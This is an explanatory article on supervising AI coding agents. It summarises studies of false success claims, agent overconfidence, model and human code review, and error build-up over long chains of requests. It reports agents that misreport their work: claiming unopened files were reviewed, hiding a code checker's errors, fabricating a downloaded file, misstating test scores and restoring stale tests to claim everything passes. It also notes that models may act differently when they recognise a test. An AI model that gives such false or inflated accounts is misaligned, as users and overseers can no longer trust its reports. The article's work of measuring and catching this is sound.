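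In a second test, coding agents carried out tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. They reported success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). This figure is a poor guide to current agents because the test used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out runs that ended without a status.

Advani also tested whether five models, some of which had also served as agents in the study, could recognise false claims of success. Given one real success and one false one from customer service, the best model picked out the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program trained on word patterns reached about 83%. Confident closing language made the models more likely to judge a task complete, whether or not it was. GPT-6 Astra may have done better because it is a stronger model, but Yang and colleagues also asked it about individual claims rather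 than whole tasks.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested with 12 models from 2026 whether agents did the work they reported, which is a separate question from whether the task succeeded. They asked agents to review a set of files that fitted within each model's context window, for example in a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

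In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The final reports on these incomplete reviews divided as follows:

- 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review.
- 27.5% did not mention the gap.
- 19.6% admitted that the review was incomplete.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their users knew that some files still needed review.

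Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore don't apply to ordinary requests, such as a one-line fix. They are more relevant when someone asks an agent to check "every file" or "all uses" of a function.

An admission of failure appears to be much more reliable than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents. The records contradicted nine of the builders' final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In six of the nine, the task was to create a new agent, and in four of those six, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

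### What an agent's confidence is worth

A user might ask the agent how likely its patch is to work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work, it could read the project but not run code. During the work, it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In another version, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

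The table shows the average estimates, in percent. They come from models of late 2025 on difficult tasks.

| Model | Actual success | Before | Three-quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 | 70 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates after finishing the work averaged 73%, but its success rate was 35%, so it was overconfident by 38 percentage points. A user who trusted these estimates and accepted 100 patches would expect about 73 to work, but only about 35 would.

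An error this large can change the decision to review a patch. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and reliably exposes a wrong patch, while accepting a wrong patch leads to an hour of repairs. With a 73% chance of success, skipping the review adds an average of 0.27 × 60 ≈ 16 minutes of repairs, so skipping it seems worthwhile. With the actual rate of 35%, the average is 0.65 × 60 = 39 minutes, almost twice as long as the review.

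A team could correct for this by keeping its own count of how many patches turned out to work. That would improve the average estimate, but it would not identify the faulty patches. Estimates made after the work did little to identify them either. Given one working and one faulty patch, the working one would receive the higher estimate 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model.

Seeing the patch may have made the estimates worse. On one task in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success, because the patch depended on the exact name of a setting that it could not look up. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after seeing the patch, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

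The agent's stated confidence usually fell as it worked, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A growing list of worries in an agent's messages is therefore weak evidence that the work is going badly.

Asking the agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For example, one failed patch to the book catalogue Open Library added a field to the list of data that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The agent asked to look for bugs noticed that later code still left the field out of the result, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

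For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the request lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so it did not help tell them apart. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad patches, but this difference could be due to chance. The bugs found by such a search are more useful than the new percentage, because a user can check each one.

### Why agents overstate their work

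**Training that rewards finished-looking work.** If the program or person grading an answer can't see whether the agent did the work, a confident report may earn a better grade than one that admits a gap. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. They also cite research in which training on human ratings improved models' ability to convince the raters more than it improved the correctness of their answers.

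The same habit could develop even with accurate graders. If the training tasks are so easy that the agent always finishes them, doing the work and reporting it as done earn the same reward. The difference appears only later, when a task is long enough for the agent to leave part of it out.

OpenAI tried to correct o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in tests by Smyth and colleagues they were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This suggests that the training did not carry over to long file reviews, but to test the explanation, researchers would have to train the same model with and without rewards for accurate reports.

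Agents usually write their reports from a long conversation, with no separate record of what they checked, and the evidence in that conversation may be missing or incomplete. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered out all of a code checker's output except a summary line, which gave the number of files it had examined and noted that it had changed none of them. The agent then told the user that the code had no problems. That summary line appears even when the checker finds errors, and a later check found one.

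Delegation can also remove evidence, because the main agent may receive only a summary of what its helpers did. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate, the agents opened more of the files. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the Claude models gave misleading reports more often than when they worked alone. The GPT models gave misleading reports on almost all of their incomplete reviews, whether or not they delegated.

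A missing record can't explain all the false claims, because agents also misreported reviews they had carried out themselves, with the evidence still in the conversation. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that the scores on two tests had stayed at zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

**Imitation of confident prose.** Models learn from a great deal of text in which people announce finished work, and may reproduce the wording without doing the work. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning often explained why an action should have succeeded instead of checking whether it had. Imitation could explain this, but so could training that rewarded claims of success. Models from different companies probably learn from similar text, so imitation alone is unlikely to explain rates that range from 13% to 79%.

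Some false reports also come with fabricated files. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not download a file because the download tool was unavailable. They made up the contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success. Checking only that the file existed would not have revealed the fabrication.

Of the three explanations, rewards for work that looks finished have the best support, though most of the evidence is indirect. None of the three explanations requires an intention to deceive.

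### What AI companies measure

AI companies test some of this behaviour themselves and publish the results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task, but also as less honest under pressure. When instructed to make a statement it knows is false but considers fairly harmless, the model complies more often than other recent Claude models.

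Anthropic's own test and an outside test gave very different results for the earlier Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's June system card, in which Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of 100 runs. Both results can be right because the tests used different tasks. A model may be honest about a short piece of code and still claim to have read a file it never opened.

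Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit conversations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card does not estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether good honesty results in such audits would hold in ordinary use.

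OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that a lack of observed failures in the company's own tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. System cards are useful for comparing a company's models on the same test, but they can't replace checking the agent's report on a particular task.

### Matching each claim to evidence

Suppose the tennis club's agent has corrected the `clashes` function and reports that members can no longer double-book a court, that all tests pass, and that the new version is live. Each claim needs a command that could have shown it to be false, the command's output, and a link to the current code.

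| Claim | Command and output | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Members can't double-book a court | A test requests 8 to 12 when another member has 9 to 11, and the website refuses | Every page that saves a booking uses the corrected check |
| All tests pass | The complete test output, including skipped tests | Nobody has edited the code since that run |
| The new version is live | A request to the live site returns its version identifier | The identifier matches the commit that contains the fix |

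The last column matters because genuine evidence can come from a different version of the code. If the agent runs the tests and then tidies one more function, the test output doesn't cover that change. Running the tests again after the last edit solves this. The command `git status` lists changes that the agent has not yet committed, and `git log -1` shows the latest commit, which the user can compare with the one on the live site.

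The user should take the output from the harness's log or run the command themselves. Output quoted in the report is weaker evidence because the model may have shortened it or made it up. The user should also check whether the agent filtered the output, as in the code checker case.

Claims that use words such as "all", "everywhere" and "fully" need a count to support them. If the agent reports that it has reviewed all 40 files, the log should show that it opened all 40, but it may not have read each one in full. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, 17.8% of the runs that touched every file covered less than half of the lines.

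It helps to ask the agent at the start to list what it ran and what happened, and to list separately what it did not check. With an accurate report on the plugin that hung, the user would have known that it had started with a stand-in but still needed testing in the real program. The list of unchecked items can also be incomplete, but the *AgentSWE* results suggest that the gaps an agent does admit are usually real.

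When time is short, the user should focus on the claims that most affect the decision to merge or publish the code. A false claim that a security fix is live leaves users exposed, so it matters more than a wrong number of to-do items, which may be harmless. The user should also look for changes that the report omits. Running `git diff --stat` with the commit from before the agent started lists every tracked file that differs from that commit and how many lines changed. If the club asked only for a new booking check and the list includes the invoice page, the agent needs to explain why.

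## Having a person or another model review the code

Comparing an agent's report with the log shows what the agent did, but not whether the code is right. Many teams have a reviewer judge that by examining each patch before anyone merges it. The reviewer can be the same model in a new conversation, which is quick, but the model may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. A different model may not share it. A person is slower, but may know rules that aren't written in any file. A team can also combine these reviewers.

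### How to score a reviewer

A reviewer can accept wrong code or reject correct code. Overall accuracy says little about either error. If 80% of patches are correct, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it is right 80% of the time. Youden's J avoids this problem:

```
J = share of wrong code rejected
    + share of correct code accepted − 1
```

A perfect reviewer scores 1. One who accepts 90% of patches at random scores 0.1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.

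Suppose a reviewer rejects 20% of wrong patches and accepts 90% of correct ones. Then J is 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1. If 20 of 100 patches are wrong, this reviewer rejects 4 of them, along with 8 of the 80 correct ones. The reviewer accepts the other 88 patches, of which 72 (82%) are correct, compared with 80% without review.

### Ten models as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review code written by the same ten models. For each model, they paired 109 wrong implementations with correct ones that the model had written for the same requests in other attempts. Each reviewer therefore judged 2,180 implementations. Reviewers were not told which model had written the code, but they could write and run their own tests, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time per review.

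The table shows seven of the ten reviewers. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted, % | Correct code rejected, % | J | Pairs told apart, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 0.15 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 9.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 6.7 |
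| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.9 | 41.5 | 0.04 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 41.6 | 57.1 | 0.01 | 8.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 | 0.01 | 8.6 |

Seven of the ten models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. On average, the ten models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

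Judging by its figures, GPT-6 Astra gave both versions the same verdict in about 84% of the pairs. Its verdict therefore depended much more on the request than on whether the code was correct. A team that switched from a lenient reviewer to a strict one would get more rejections but learn hardly anything more about which code was correct.

Some models were also more likely to accept wrong code they had written themselves, even without being told it was theirs. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference. A different model is therefore the better choice of reviewer, but the low J scores show that it is not reliable either.

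The reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of the reviews. Counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two percentage points, so a lack of testing does not explain the reviewers' failures. The tests were often wrong, however. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the request alone, and the correct human implementation passed only 30% to 56% of these test sets.

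### What more effort buys

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason and how many commands they run before answering. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models at three effort settings. The reviewers judged 90 agent-written patches for Django that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Each reviewer received the issue and the project with the patch applied, and could run code but not search the internet.

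The researchers first labelled the patches with the strengthened tests of Yu and colleagues, which rejected 60 of the 90. After the reviews, they rechecked every label and changed 11. They relabelled eight patches from wrong to correct, seven of them because the failing test checked an implementation detail that the issue never specified. They relabelled three from correct to wrong because each failed on an input that the tests didn't cover. This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

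| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Cost per review, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 | 3 | 0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 | 7 | 0.004 |
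| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.008 |

Every model caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low, though for Sonnet the difference narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Opus achieved almost all of its improvement by medium effort. Raising its effort from low to medium cost about 41 cents for each additional wrong patch it caught, and going from medium to high cost $2.30 for each. The two smaller models still improved noticeably between medium and high effort.

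Even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, about one in eleven of those that Opus accepts at medium effort is still wrong. Two of the researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has a model review every change, so a more favourable result would have suited the company better.

Running the same reviewer again would probably add little. The researchers repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, and no verdict changed. Adding a second model helped somewhat more. Opus at medium effort caught 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort caught 27, with 22 caught by both. A team that rejected every patch either model rejected would have caught 34, for 8% more than the cost of Opus alone, but would also have rejected between 4 and 6 of the 35 correct patches.

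The written comments were often more useful than the verdict. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong. Of the 232 rejections, 216 included an input that produced a wrong result, or a command and its output, which a person can quickly rerun. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 described a real defect that the original programmers' fix also has.

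The reviewers may have been right to accept some of the patches counted as wrong. For each of these patches, a model judged whether the issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It answered yes for only 6 patches and no for 32, and was unsure about 14. The other three had not failed a test. Opus at medium effort accepted only one of the six. No person checked these judgements, and six patches are far too few for a reliable rate, but the reviewers may miss fewer serious defects than the table suggests. Without the 32 doubtful patches, the study no longer shows that high effort beats low effort for any of the models.

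### Why the two experiments disagree

Claude Opus 5.5, run at high effort in both experiments, scored a J of 0.49 on the Django patches but only 0.15 in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Access to tools does not explain the gap, because in both experiments the reviewers could read the project and run their own tests but could not see the tests that determined the label.

This may be partly due to where the reviewers had to look. Shen and colleagues presented each patch as a single commit on top of the original project, along with the issue it was meant to resolve. Cuadron and Gupta also counted an implementation as wrong if it broke an earlier test, so the fault could be in behaviour that the request under review did not mention. A reviewer who checked only whether the code met the request would miss such a fault.

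The choice of patches probably matters too. Cuadron and Gupta paired every wrong implementation with a correct one for the same request, so a reviewer gained nothing by being stricter about difficult requests. Most of the 68 Django issues had only a wrong patch or only a correct one, so a reviewer could score well by distrusting patches for difficult issues, without recognising the fault.

Familiarity with Django does not seem to have helped. Given only the text of an issue, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines changed by the official fix that did not appear in the issue, so it had probably seen many of these fixes in training. Yet it accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its review relied on a fix it remembered, compared with 46% otherwise. Perhaps it compared the patch with the remembered fix and overlooked the differences, but those patches may also have been harder to judge.

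### Tests as a filter for wrong patches

A team can ask a model for tests instead of a verdict, and reject every patch that fails them. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. Agents wrote tests for 619 issues in ten programming languages. The researchers then ran the tests on 82,579 patches from many agents. Of these patches, 27,749 had passed the official tests and 54,830 had failed.

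| Author of the tests | Wrong patches rejected, % | Correct patches accepted, % | J | Issues with no error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6 | 50.2 | 0.39 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 0.53 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 0.51 | 5.5 |

The last column counts an issue only if the tests failed on the original faulty program, passed with the official fix, and gave the correct result for every other patch. This standard is very strict because each issue has an average of 133 patches.

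These J values, calculated from the previous two columns, are much higher than those in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. However, the patches came from many kinds of agents, so some of the wrong ones probably had faults that almost any test would catch. The researchers had also removed issues whose official tests were weak or required a particular implementation, so the labels were more reliable.

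Tests can also reject many correct patches. If 20 of 100 patches are wrong, GPT-5.6-sol's tests would accept about 2 of them, along with 40 of the 80 correct ones. About 95% of the accepted patches would then be correct. Losing half of the correct patches is reasonable if an agent has produced twenty candidates and the team needs only one, but it works poorly if every rejection sends a programmer looking for a mistake that may not exist.

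One of the issues concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a user listed several default network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the faulty version and passed with the official fix. But the test didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests did, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error message when the list was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue mentioned neither the order nor the empty list.

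A failed test of this kind is a reason to reread the request. If the request doesn't make the intended behavior clear, someone has to decide what the program should do before anyone can say whether the patch is wrong.

### How people review AI pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by agents, and a person took part in reviewing the other 16%. The 61% includes any pull request that a maintainer read and approved without writing a comment, so it overstates how much code was merged unread.

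In a comparison within the same projects, people took part in reviewing AI agents' pull requests about as often as those by human programmers (30.1% and 30.8%). Among the reviewed pull requests, however, people worked without any AI reviewer on 25% of the human programmers' and only 8% of the agents'. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human programmers' pull requests. A long discussion under a pull request is therefore weak evidence that a person has examined the code.

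Reviewing AI-written code seems to take up more of people's time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of software work from 718 companies and compared companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents increased the amount of code programmers produced, but the companies' software output rose by less. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become the bottleneck.

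In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Few objected to a pull request just because AI had written it. They were willing to review one if the change was limited in scope, the contributor explained the reason for it and answered questions, somebody had checked it beyond the project's automatic tests, and a named person would maintain the code once it was merged. Otherwise, the reviewer has to do work the contributor has avoided, by figuring out the purpose of the change and testing it.

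Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had AI policies. Of these policies, 78% allowed contributions written with AI, and 74% required a person to be involved.

These studies describe how people review code but did not test whether the reviewers were right. Human reviewers can disagree and make mistakes. The maintainers who reviewed patches from SWE-bench Verified rejected about a third of the human-written ones, although their projects had already merged them, and the experts who checked Cloudflare's OAuth library missed a serious flaw.

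### Felt speed and measured speed

Review takes time, and a programmer who feels that AI has already saved hours may see little harm in skipping part of it, or may not count the time it takes. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how accurate such feelings are. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* includes a summary of the trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

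The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

That slowdown is out of date as a measure of current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, since both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time.

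The true effect was probably larger, because the developers kept some of the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to record their time. METR (2026) considers it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much.

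A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem of selected tasks by asking everyone to speed up the same program, which trains a model. People who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence of progress between the two models, but nobody in the pilot worked without AI.

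Programmers' own estimates are higher still. In May 2026, METR published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of this increase of any group, possibly because they were thinking of the 2025 trial's results. No experiment has tested whether programmers in late 2026 misjudge their speed as badly as those in 2025 did.

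A team can find out for itself by recording the time from the request to the accepted change, including review and later repairs. Asking programmers how long the coding took would leave out the stage that Chen and Stratton found to be the bottleneck.

### Where review effort pays

Keeping patches small is the easiest way to start. If the tennis club's agent corrects the `clashes` function and reorganises the invoice page in the same patch, a reviewer has to work out which job each changed line belongs to. If the agent submits two patches instead, the first should change which bookings the website refuses, and the second should change nothing that a member can see. Each is then easy to test, and an unexpected result suggests a mistake. The survey shows only that reviewers want small patches. No study here measured how patch size affects the number of errors they catch.

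Reviewers also need evidence, or they will spend their time recreating it. The patch should therefore come with the commands and output that support the agent's report, and a list of what the agent did not check. A model reviewer should also provide evidence for its findings. Its instructions can ask it to report every concern, with the command that demonstrates it, even when it accepts the patch, so that a person can read concerns that the verdict alone would hide.

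Running the code helps most when the reviewer knows what the result should be. The models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment ran many tests but had to work out the expected results. If the treasurer has written down which pairs of bookings clash, a model reviewer can test the function against that list. A person can go further and try to book an occupied court on a test copy of the website, which also shows whether the booking page calls the corrected function.

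It is sensible to combine human review with review by a model from a different company than the model that wrote the code, set to medium or high effort. A model review costs about ten cents, so it is worth running on every patch. A person can look into the model's objections first, but its approval should not shorten the human review by much. If one patch in six is wrong before review, one in eleven of the approved patches is still wrong, even with the better of the two results for Opus 5.5.

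## Leaving an agent to work through many requests alone

Reviewing every patch takes time, so some users give an agent a list of requests and look only at the final result. Suppose the tennis club's treasurer gives an agent twenty requests to work through overnight. If the agent fails 4.5% of requests, and the failures are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance is 82%. For a 90% chance, the agent could fail no more than about one request in 190.

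In practice, the failures may not be independent. An early mistake can make later requests harder, but the agent may also later find and fix it.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench to measure what happens in such a run. Each request reproduces a change that programmers made to both a project's code and its tests. Language models wrote the request descriptions from the new tests, without seeing the programmers' code. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from 140 projects.

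The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the project as the previous request left it. After each submission, the researchers run the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. They never show the agent the results, and they give it the next request whether or not the tests pass. Ten agents attempted every chain eight times.

The study reports several success rates, which measure different things:

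- Agents completed 95% of requests when they received them singly, on sound code.
- Within chains, they completed 66% to 84% of requests, depending on the model.
- They completed 51% of chains, meaning that every hidden test passed at the end.
- They completed 39% of chains without a single silent miss or regression on the way.

The rate within chains is so much lower than 95% mainly because old failures remain. On 18% of the requests, nothing new failed but a test of earlier work was still failing, while something new failed on only 8.6%.

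| Model | Requests completed within chains, % | Chains complete at the end, % | Chains with no failure on the way, % | Chains with a regression, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 50.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2 | 53.2 | 38.7 | 35.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2 | 51.5 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 42.4 |

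Agents that had made no mistake so far failed 3% to 6% of their next requests, depending on the model, and this rate was no lower at the end of a chain than at the start. Compounding the rate therefore gives a good estimate of the share of chains completed without a mistake. For Opus 5.5, the estimate is 56.8%, and the actual share was 55.7% on first attempts.

The failures were concentrated in certain chains, however. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed the same 44 chains and completed the same 46. When two agents both failed in a chain, their first failures came at the same request in 45% of cases, compared with about 5% if the positions had been random. Changing the harness did not help. Four of the models completed no more chains in Codex CLI or two other harnesses than in the simple one the researchers used.

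### Building on code that nobody has checked

Agents might do worse in chains of requests because their own code is harder to build on than a programmer's, or because it contains undetected mistakes. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project. Programmers had written all the earlier code in one version. In the other, the agent had written the code for the earlier requests, retrying each until it passed the hidden tests.

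Across eleven models, success rates averaged only one point lower on the agent's code than on the programmers' code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

The researchers then let five agents continue after a silent miss. The table shows how often three of them failed the tests for the next request, excluding failures carried over from the earlier mistake.

| Model | After a request that passed, % | After a silent miss, % | Same requests as after a miss, on the programmers' code, % |
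|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 5.6 |

Comparing only the first two columns exaggerates the harm, because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. The last column corrects for this. Fable 5's failure rate rose by 18 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 24, and harder requests account for about 9 points of each increase. Broken code accounts for the rest, and for all of Kimi K3's increase, though Fable 5's remaining 9 points could be due to chance.

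Cuadron and Gupta conclude that undetected mistakes cause most of the loss, rather than who wrote the code. Their data clearly show that authorship matters little. An undetected mistake makes later requests more likely to fail, but it probably does more damage by staying in the program. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. Of the 1,697 first attempts in which something broke, only 360 (21%) ended with everything working. One unnoticed mistake is therefore usually enough to spoil a chain, even if the agent gets every later request right.

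### How the mistakes arise

Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6-sol classify the 4,787 requests at which something new had failed. They describe four causes:

- The agent broke behaviour that the request had not asked it to change. This caused 28% of all failures and 44% of the first failures in a chain.
- It left part of the description unimplemented (14%).
- It wrote code that gave the wrong result (11%), or correct code that the program never reached (7%).
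- It trusted its own tests, so it didn't notice the other mistakes.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run was again a weak predictor of whether a submission was correct. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for that request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

In 85% of cases where an agent's first failure was a regression, the agent broke something it had added or changed for an earlier request in the same chain, typically about three requests before.

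One example comes from cleo, a Python library for writing command-line programs. GPT-5.6-sol correctly added three requested decorators, markers that a programmer can place above a function to turn it into a command. The next request, which the agent handled in a new conversation, was for a way to combine the decorators on one function. The agent searched the project's history for existing behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators had only just been added, and wrote, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then changed two of the decorators so that they no longer worked alone, and submitted the result after its own checks had passed.

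Outdated tests can have the same effect. In another chain, an early request was to remove a colon from a program's output. Fable 5 removed it, but the project still contained two old tests that required the colon. Two requests later, in a new conversation, Fable 5 saw these tests fail, put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed.

BOBA-Bench makes such regressions more likely than they would be in a well-run project, where the tests for finished features stay with the code. When the researchers left the tests for earlier requests in the project, GPT-5.6-sol's and Fable 5's success rates on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points, whether they were building on human or agent code. Part of the gain may come from names and conventions that the agents can see in the tests.

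A second model reran the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or contradicted it. The agents' true completion rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than reported. The shares for each cause are also rough, because two models' labels matched in only 55% of cases in an earlier check of the method.

### What one message recovers

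A user who tries a new feature can often tell that something is wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much this kind of feedback helps an agent. If a hidden test for the chain's requests failed after any of the first 19 requests, they sent the agent the last description again with a message that verification had failed. The agent had one chance to repair the project before the next request.

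The message raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained the most (22 points) and GPT-5.6-sol the least (1 point). The gains for three of the ten models could be due to chance. With the message, agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without it.

The repairs also increased the share of chains in which working behaviour broke, by 3 to 9 points, probably because the agent had to fix the code in a new conversation with no record of how it had written it. Restarting the agent on the same broken code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the information in the message.

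In a separate experiment, the researchers compared repeating the bare message with naming the tests that had failed. Two models attempted the repair in a new conversation and two in the conversation where they had made the mistake.

| Model | Conversation | Mistakes repaired after one bare message, % | After repeated bare messages, % | After one message naming the tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
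| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | 16.8 | 28.8 (four rounds) | 44.5 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | New | 12.6 | 14.4 (four rounds) | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Same | 30.0 | 53.9 (eight rounds) | 46.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Same | 29.5 | 58.7 (eight rounds) | 46.8 |

Naming the tests once worked better than repeating the bare message four times for the two models in a new conversation, and about as well as three rounds of the bare message for the other two. Naming the tests also led to larger changes, which broke other tests more often (in 12% of Opus 5.5's repair rounds, versus 7% after the bare message). So the agent needs to rerun the earlier tests after every repair.

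People who watch an agent may report a fault that isn't there. The researchers simulated this on 100 chains by rejecting some correct submissions at random. When the agents continued in the same conversation, about 98% of these false alarms did no harm. GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of the chains with no feedback and 64% with accurate feedback. It still completed 64% when one in ten correct submissions were rejected, but only 53% when half were.

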